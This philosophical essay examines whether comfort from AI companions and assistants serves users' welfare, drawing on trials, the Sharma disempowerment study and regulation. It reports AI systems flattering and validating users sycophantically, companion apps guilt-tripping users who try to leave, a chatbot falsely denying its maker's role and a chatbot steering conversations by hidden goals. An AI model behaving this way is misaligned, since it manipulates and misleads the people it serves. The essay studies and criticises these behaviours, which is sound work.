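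In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 access and put 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among the depressed participants had fallen by an average of 6.1 points for those with access and 2.6 points for those on the waiting list. The effect was large, about 0.85 standard deviations, and was just as large after eight weeks.

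These results do not show that Therabot works four times as well as a companion. Its users began with much worse symptoms, so they had more room to improve, and the trial measured depression, not loneliness. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it get no attention and know that they are missing something. They might have improved as much as Therabot's users if they had been given a chatbot that was merely kind. Therabot's users could keep using it until the eighth week, so the trial does not show that they had learned skills they could use without it. A better test would randomly assign lonely people to a chatbot that teaches or one that only comforts, take both chatbots away, and measure how the people were doing some months later.

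### The endorsement test

Owen might answer that he does not care about averages. He likes talking to his companion, and he can surely judge his own evenings better than researchers can from a survey. The philosopher L. W. Sumner takes this kind of answer seriously. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he argues that a person's welfare consists in being happy with her life, but only if her happiness is authentic, meaning both informed and autonomous.

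Sumner describes a woman who has relied for years on the devotion of a partner who was deceiving her. When she finds out, she may decide that her happiness was a sham, or she may still be glad of those years. Sumner leaves that judgment to her. On his view, a person can be adequately informed without knowing everything, and a fact matters only if learning it would change how she feels about her life. Nozick valued contact with reality and would have been stricter.

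Sumner requires happiness to be autonomous because people can be satisfied for bad reasons. A person may be content because she grew up being told to expect little, or because someone manipulated her. Sumner gives weight to a person's judgment of her life because it is her own, and in these cases it may not be. But he would take people at their word unless there was a particular reason to doubt them.

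The endorsement test applies Sumner's condition to a single benefit. A benefit passes if the person would approve of it, and of how it came about, if she were informed and free of undue influence. It can pass even if someone else delivered it to her and she did not achieve it herself. Ruth's sedative passes easily because she knew what it was and chose it for good reasons.

### What satisfied users know

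In *All too human?*, Shevlin distinguishes *ironic* from *unironic* ways of treating a chatbot as a person. An ironic user talks about his companion's moods much as a reader talks about a fictional character's, while an unironic user believes the companion really has them. Shevlin thinks many users' reports are best read as unironic, though he says opinions vary widely and the evidence is thin.

Some users know that their companion is a program, but knowing this doesn't change how they feel. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a man on Reddit who calls his Replika "a program" and then worries about what will become of her when he can no longer talk to her. The thought upset him so much that he stopped talking to her for a day. He is informed in the ordinary sense, but his worry makes sense only if a program can be lonely.

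Owen may also not know some less obvious facts, such as that trials have found little lasting benefit, or that his companion's maker could change it overnight. He cannot rely on the companion to tell him. One chatbot in Monti and colleagues' study claimed that its maker had nothing to do with what it said. If Owen learned all this and still wanted his nightly conversation, he would meet the first half of Sumner's condition. If he felt cheated, his earlier satisfaction would count for less.

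### Whether the product shaped the approval

A companion can also change what its users want. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who used a warm AI for a month wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than people who used a cold one. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. People with a warm AI also felt sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the weeks, although they found the AI less engaging and felt less understood by it. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 11 people who have personal conversations with a warm AI instead of political ones with a cold AI, one more person will follow this pattern.

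People can come to want more of any enjoyable activity, or more time with a friend. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to chatbots, describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Over the next four weeks, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. A growing wish to use something is therefore not enough to show undue influence.

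The same review describes an audit of how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Five of them used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that he would miss something, which kept people talking longer. These tactics are a better candidate for undue influence, because they work on the user's sense of obligation without giving him a reason to stay. A good friend who said "don't go yet" would mean it, and would also want Owen to sleep.

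Knox and colleagues also warn that designers may serve what a user wants now and ignore what he wants to want, as if giving a cigarette to someone who is trying to stop smoking. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's conversations with companions, one participant told the chatbot that she felt "really sad" to be venting to an AI because she had nobody else. She wanted the conversation but did not approve of needing it, so the comfort fails the endorsement test by her own judgment.

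Owen could test his approval of the app by putting it away for a month, or until he no longer missed it, and then deciding whether to go back. Tess was in a similar position when she asked for Prozac again after eight months without it. He would learn little from missing the companion during the first week, since Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that people can miss something they no longer enjoy much.

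The test depends on what a person would think if she were informed and free of influence, which nobody can observe. Anyone who dislikes chatbots can therefore claim that satisfied users must be deluded. Sumner's presumption in favour of what people say protects users from this claim, but it also means that many users will pass the test even though a product has shaped their approval in ways nobody has noticed.

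### When the company changes the product

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned Replika, partly because children might see sexual content. At about the same time, Luka, the company behind Replika, removed erotic role-play for everyone. Users complained that their companions had become cold or forgetful. One told a reporter that "they took away my best friend", and another felt that the company had lobotomized his Replika. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to an earlier version.

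Owners of the robot Moxie had less chance to object. Embodied, an American company, sold it for $799 as a companion for children aged about five to ten. Moxie talked with children about their feelings and practised social skills with them, but it needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024, Embodied announced that an investor had pulled out, that it would have to close, and that the robots would then stop working. It sent parents a letter to help them explain this to their children. Embodied later released software that let owners with technical skills run a Moxie from their own computers.

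Users chose almost everything about their Replikas, but their choices held only as long as Luka allowed. The users depended on Luka's favour, much as the disabled woman depended on her volunteers. Luka may have had good reasons for the change, and Embodied ran out of money, so neither company need have been callous. But a person can lose a companion this way without a quarrel or a death, and on the same day as thousands of others.

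People also lose human friends, and may grieve for them much longer. Owen would be worst off if the companion had replaced other friends. A child who had learned from Moxie how to join in a game would keep that skill after the robot stopped, so the skill would pass the withdrawal test, unlike the comfort she got from talking to the robot.

### Comfort from something that cannot care

Monti and colleagues think the comfort would be deficient even if the company never changed anything. Replika is marketed as a caring companion, but it cannot care, so users give attention and affection to something that cannot return them. Users also come to see themselves partly through a relationship with nobody else in it. Monti and colleagues call this a subtle form of dehumanization, and think better software would not cure it because the relationship would still lack another person.

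This account convincingly explains why a companion chatbot is not a friend. The user gets company without friendship, as in the case of the actor whom a benefactor secretly pays. The account is less convincing as a general objection to the comfort, since people also find comfort in diaries and novels, which cannot care about them. Much of the argument depends on what Replika promises. A chatbot that never claimed to miss anyone would mislead its users less, though it would still be unable to reciprocate.

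Some people turn to chatbots precisely because they don't have to give anything in return. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions in which people described confiding in AI. They liked being able to do so at any hour without being judged or burdening anyone. They used it to sort out their feelings, question their beliefs and rehearse difficult conversations. If Owen rehearses inviting his colleague to go cycling and then invites her, the chatbot has helped him do something himself, much as an instructor helped Nina.

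Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. These students were lonelier than most, but about three times as many said Replika had stimulated their contact with other people as said it had displaced it. Thirty said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group, and because it surveyed people who were still using the app, it may have missed those the app had disappointed. But the results do count against the assumption that time with a chatbot always replaces time with people.

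A companion chatbot can both help and harm the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more trouble controlling their use. Whether they are better off overall depends partly on what they would otherwise be doing. A housebound man with no visitors may lose little by talking to a chatbot every evening, but a student in her first week at university could lose the chance to make friends.

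### Rules on emotional dependence

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, its operator must make clear that it is not. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referring users to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is a machine and that they should take a break. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that restriction.

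China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, address dependence more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would bar providers from designing services to replace users' social contact or induce dependence. Providers would have to assess how dependent their users were and step in if someone seemed addicted. They would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, avoid obstructing users who wanted to leave, and give notice before withdrawing a feature.

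Under the endorsement test, California's reminders add little, because most users, like Owen, already know that their companion is a machine. A ban on obstructing people who want to leave would do more for Owen's autonomy, because it addresses the kind of farewell that the audit found. But assessing dependence would require the company to monitor how its users feel, and it could use that knowledge to sell subscriptions to the most attached users.

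Neither California's law nor the Chinese draft requires a company to keep a companion running. A duty to give notice would not have kept Moxie running, but a warning that it relied on the company's servers might have helped parents decide whether to buy one.

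## General assistants that respond to a user's mood

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write code, plan holidays and explain tax forms, but they also respond when users describe their feelings. People who would never download a companion chatbot may still tell a general assistant about a bad day. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) cites a survey in which 30% of teenagers reported having serious conversations with an AI instead of with people.

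Suppose Hannah, a chemistry student, types "I failed my exam and I feel worthless" to an assistant. The assistant could reply in at least four ways.

1. It could soothe her by telling her that this sounds painful, that she is not worthless, and that she does not have to solve anything tonight.
2. It could distract her with a film quiz.
3. It could supply a kinder interpretation, for example by pointing out that she passed her other four exams and had mentioned having flu the week before this one.
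4. It could ask questions that help her find a kinder interpretation herself. What does she think the result shows about her? Would she think the same of a friend who had failed?

Any of these might leave Hannah in a better mood by bedtime. (If she seemed to be at risk of harming herself, getting her help would come first, and the choice between the four would hardly matter.)

### The seven tests applied to the four replies

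The table gives the most natural result of each test. The withdrawal results are guesses, since they depend on what Hannah would remember and use later.

| Test | Soothing | Distraction | Kinder interpretation | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | Passes | Passes | Passes, if she believes it | Fails, because she has to do the thinking |
| Replacement | Passes, unless she would have phoned a friend | Passes | Fails, if she cares about working it out herself | Passes, because the thinking is still hers |
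| Preference-tracking | Depends on the assistant | Depends on the assistant | Depends on the assistant | Depends on the assistant |
| Credit | Little for Hannah | Little for Hannah | Some, for judging that it is right | Most of it, if the questions are open |
| Withdrawal | Relief probably fades | Relief may end with the quiz | The belief may last | The belief and the method may last |
| Fit | Partly | Fails | Passes, if it is accurate | Passes, if her answers are accurate |
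| Endorsement | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes, if she wanted to think about it |

Failing an exam is a good reason to be disappointed, and perhaps to worry about the resit, but not to feel worthless. Ideally, a reply would relieve only the feeling of worthlessness. Soothing can easily relieve the disappointment too, and a quiz just distracts Hannah from both. A kinder interpretation corrects her mistaken belief that she is worthless, but the assistant knows only what she has typed, so it would be guessing if it told her the exam was unfair. Questions have an advantage because Hannah knows what happened, although they may also remind her that she started revising two days before the exam. In that case, some regret would be appropriate too.

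In *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, Farina gives a reason to leave fitting feelings alone. She draws on the view that emotions make people more aware of their values and so help them check whether they are acting on those values. Hannah's disappointment may remind her how much she wants to be a chemist. If an assistant always talked her out of such feelings, she might find it harder to see that she should study differently.

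Farina mainly worries about manipulation, which in her view occurs when people have no access to the reasons behind an influence on them. Hannah can see why anyone would comfort her, so ordinary soothing is not manipulation. It could become manipulation if the developer had designed it to keep her talking. Farina also accepts that some people would want a nudge away from an emotion they cannot control.

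The result of the credit test depends on how the assistant words its questions. "Isn't one exam a tiny part of your degree?" gives Hannah a kinder interpretation, phrased as a question. An open question leaves her more to do, but she may be too upset to do it.

The preference-tracking test applies to the assistant, not to individual replies. The assistant would fail if Hannah wrote back that she just wanted cheering up and it asked her another question, or if she asked for help understanding what went wrong and it sent more sympathy.

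### Why training on ratings can favour quick relief

The reply Hannah gets depends largely on how the developer trained the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common training method.

1. People rate or compare possible replies.
2. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict which replies people prefer.
3. The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly.

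Developers now also train assistants on text generated from written descriptions of how an assistant should behave, but according to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback is still central.

People usually rate a reply soon after reading it. By then Hannah knows whether she feels better, but not whether she will cope any better with her next bad result. If being soothed feels better tonight than being asked questions, her rating will make soothing replies slightly more likely for everyone who sends a similar message. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding that comfort is better for people.

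In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) call this focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They point out that ratings easily capture emotional relief but are much less informative about whether people are becoming better or worse at managing their own emotions. They base their argument on other people's research and do not measure the effect themselves. They also accept that training is not the only cause of the long-term harms they discuss.

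### Comfort and coaching over sixty days

Some invented numbers show how much the timing of a measurement can matter. Suppose Hannah rates her mood from 0 to 10 every evening, and that without any help it would be 5 on the first day. A comforting assistant adds 2 points each evening, but she gets slightly worse at coping alone, so her unaided mood falls by 0.05 a day. A coaching assistant, which asks questions, adds only 0.5 points, but her unaided mood rises by 0.05 a day. Her mood on day *n* is then:

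- with comfort, 7 − 0.05(*n* − 1)
- with coaching, 5.5 + 0.05(*n* − 1)

| | Comfort | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Mood on day 1 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Total over 30 days | 188.25 | 186.75 |
| Total over 60 days | 331.5 | 418.5 |
| Unaided mood after 30 days | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Comfort gives Hannah better evenings than coaching for the first 15 days, and the two are equal on day 16. Comfort has built up a lead by then, so the totals are not equal until day 31. A developer who added up the daily moods over a 30-day trial would therefore choose comfort, just before coaching overtook it. A test that took the assistant away after 30 days would favor coaching by a wide margin.

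A hedonist would recommend coaching to anyone who expected to use the assistant for more than a month. In this version, a person can prefer coaching without thinking that agency is part of welfare.

If comfort does no harm, Hannah's unaided mood stays at 5, so comfort gives her 7 every evening. Coaching still starts at 5.5 and improves by 0.05 a day, but it levels off at 6.5 on day 21. Her mood is therefore higher with comfort every evening, and so is her total over any period. After 60 days the totals are 420 for comfort and 379.5 for coaching, and the gap is growing by half a point a day.

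Someone might still prefer coaching because it has raised Hannah's unaided mood to 6, which would help if she lost the assistant, or because they expect the questions to help her pass the resit. But suppose the assistant will always be available and she will get the same marks either way. Then the only reason left to prefer coaching is that it is better for Hannah to steady herself, even if she feels a little worse every evening for the rest of her life. An Aristotelian could accept that reason, but a hedonist could not.

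The first version probably overstates the effect. A fall of 1.5 points in a month would be hard to miss in a large trial, and month-long trials of companion chatbots found little lasting change in either direction. But smaller effects could take years to appear, and those trials did not compare comforting people with coaching them.

### What developers say they aim at

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they want their assistants to give users more than momentary satisfaction. In an August 2025 post about what it was optimising ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that when someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think the decision through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give an answer. OpenAI also acknowledged that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable, and said it had withdrawn the update.

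Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave. In it, Anthropic accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

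OpenAI's example supports asking questions, but it involves a decision, and Hannah has not asked for help with one. Anthropic's standard is close to the endorsement test. It would allow soothing if Hannah would be content, on reflection, to have had a comforting evening without a lesson. The standard would be harder to meet if she came back every night.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

A company's aims are not evidence of how its assistant behaves. Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic, ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models read them. A small Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a check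 against human raters, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of theirs.

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment.

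| What the team looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be about 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and less than 1% for software development. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me". The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because others may have had similar regrets without going back to tell Claude.

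When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it was usually by validating what the user already thought rather than by making things up. Users often asked for this validation and built on it. The soothing reply carries this risk, and the kinder interpretation carries more of it. If Hannah suspected that her examiner had a grudge against her, an assistant could make her feel better by agreeing.

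The definition leaves out much of what matters to someone who values achieved welfare. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Hannah could hand every bad mood to her assistant for years and not count as disempowered, as long as her beliefs were accurate and she acted on her values. A low rate of disempowerment therefore does not show that users are managing their own moods. The team rated reliance separately, and found people who asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

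The study also supports the worry about ratings. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. They suggest that these results may reveal a weakness of training on short-term preferences, but that people may also have a robust desire to defer.

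In the same feedback, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The team could not tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users, or in the kind of people who sent feedback.

### What agreement does to people

Sharma and colleagues observed conversations, so they could not show what the assistant caused. Cheng and colleagues ran experiments on *sycophancy*, the tendency of an assistant to agree with or flatter its users too much. They first gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a dispute and other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. (The newest of these models came out in 2025, so current ones may behave differently.)

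In one experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic chatbot, told to treat the person's actions as justified, or a critical one, told to treat them as unjustified. Afterwards, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale than those who had used the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

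People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic version. They rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. They were as likely as the other group to describe their chatbot as objective, so many did not seem to realise that it was taking their side. Such a person could enjoy a conversation that she would not endorse if she knew how the chatbot worked.

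The critical version was not neutral, so part of the difference may come from people rating it lower because they felt attacked. We can't tell how a sycophantic chatbot compares with one that asks open questions. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers only to what people said they would do, not to how much they later used the chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that people became less willing to repair a conflict.

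An assistant can comfort someone without being sycophantic. It can truthfully tell Hannah that she is not worthless and that failing hurts. But if it also tells her that she did nothing wrong, she may be less inclined to change how she revises, just as the people in the experiment were less inclined to apologise.

### Designs that leave the reflection to the user

Some researchers are trying to build programs that help people reflect without doing the reflecting for them. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes five principles for journaling apps that use AI.

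1. The user starts the reflection, and its meaning comes from her.
2. The program offers more help when she needs it and steps back when she doesn't.
3. It leaves room for several interpretations.
4. It shows how it reached its suggestions.
5. It supports her growth over time, in line with her own values.

Kim and colleagues base the first principle partly on Aristotle's view that a voluntary action has its origin in the person who acts. They also use his example of a sailor who throws cargo overboard in a storm. The sailor acts under pressure, but he still chooses to save the ship. They suggest that a program may likewise help someone through a difficult moment if she keeps her own judgment.

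Kim and colleagues surveyed 20 people who had used such apps. Sixteen wanted to always or mostly start the reflection themselves, and 13 disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would still reflect their own thoughts. But at least 18 were willing to consider an AI's view of their experiences, and people generally wanted more guidance when they were sad or anxious than when they were happy. The sample is tiny, and the researchers do not claim that it represents users in general. Still, the survey suggests that someone in Hannah's position may want more help than she would on a better day.

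KRIYA, a prototype chatbot, helps people interpret their step counts and sleep. It asks users to choose a realistic range for the day instead of a single target. It also suggests possible reasons for a bad day, such as a long meeting or poor sleep, and invites users to correct them. In *Designing KRIYA*, Zhu, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested it with 18 students in single sessions, using made-up data. The median usability score was 76 out of 100, above the usual benchmark of 68. One student said it was fine for the program to be wrong as long as it presented its explanation as a guess. Another said there was "a lot going on" and wanted to click once and be done.

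Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt better, and people may react differently to their own data. But KRIYA's approach is a useful middle ground between supplying an interpretation and asking for one. An assistant could suggest to Hannah that the flu or the unfamiliar exam format might have played a part, and ask whether either sounds right. This would give her a starting point while leaving her free to reject both suggestions.

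In *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) studied how 38 students used a chatbot that mostly asked open questions and helped them set goals. Over a week, the students took the initiative in 21% of their messages, for example by deciding on a next step. They reshaped the chatbot's suggestions in 6% and simply accepted them in 5%. One student told the chatbot that its proposed deadline put her under pressure.

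These students clearly remained active, although the study did not test whether the chatbot helped them. It also excluded anyone with more than moderate symptoms of depression. Five of the 38 showed signs of *rumination*, or going over the same worry repeatedly. One kept returning to an interview that had gone badly. Questions about a failure could make rumination worse, so a film quiz may be a better reply to someone who is already ruminating.

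Persistent questions can also feel intrusive. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk for a month with a chatbot called Day, which followed conversational goals they did not know about. When it kept probing their feelings, some felt "pushed". When it abruptly changed the subject, people felt it was taking over the conversation, so distraction can seem controlling too. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants the chatbot's instructions and the profiles it had kept of them. Some found this empowering, while others felt they had been manipulated. This comes close to the endorsement test, and it shows that people can judge the same chatbot differently once they know how it worked.

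### Whether coaching is paternalistic

Suppose Hannah wants comfort, but the assistant asks what she thinks the result shows about her. She could fairly reply that she did not ask for a lesson. A friend who withheld sympathy to build her character would be treating her like a child, and a company that did this to millions of people would be deciding what sort of people they should become. If the depressed man's sister should not stop her morning calls so that he can achieve something himself, it is hard to see why a company should have more right to withhold help.

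This objection does not apply to every refusal. If the assistant won't tell Hannah that the exam was unfair because it doesn't know whether it was, it is refusing for the sake of honesty, not her character. The objection is strongest when the comfort is truthful, she wants it, and it does her no harm.

One reply is that users can choose the kind of help they get. The assistant could briefly ask Hannah whether she would like comfort, a distraction or help thinking things through. Kim and colleagues recommend offering suggestions that users can accept, put off or reject, and Zhu and colleagues suggest letting people move between open-ended reflection and more structured goals. If the assistant acted on Hannah's answer, it would pass the preference-tracking test, and she would control the kind of help she got even if the comfort itself was delivered to her.

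Choosing is harder if comfort has a hidden downside, as in the first version of the numerical example. Hannah could sensibly choose comfort on each of sixty evenings and end up much worse off than if she had chosen coaching. She could avoid this by deciding in advance, on a calm Sunday, that she wants comfort first and then one question. Her plan would resemble Ruth's arrangement with the friend who reminds her to do her breathing exercise. If Hannah then said "not tonight", a good friend would probably drop the question and bring it up the next day. An assistant could do the same, since skipping one evening would make little difference.

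The developer would still have to choose a default for users who have expressed no preference, and many people never change their settings. Comforting people first and then offering to help them think seems the easiest default to defend. It gives Hannah what she most likely wants at ten in the evening, and she can ignore the offer. But it would be easy to spoil, for example by repeating the offer every few minutes.

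Letting users choose between comfort and questions does not settle whether agency is part of welfare. Suppose Hannah knows that comfort would make every evening slightly happier, without making her worse off later, and still prefers to work things out herself. Then an assistant that asks questions gives her what she wants, even if a hedonist thinks she is making a mistake. If she chooses comfort instead, an Aristotelian may think she is missing part of a good life. He could tell her so, but his view would not entitle a company to withhold the comfort.
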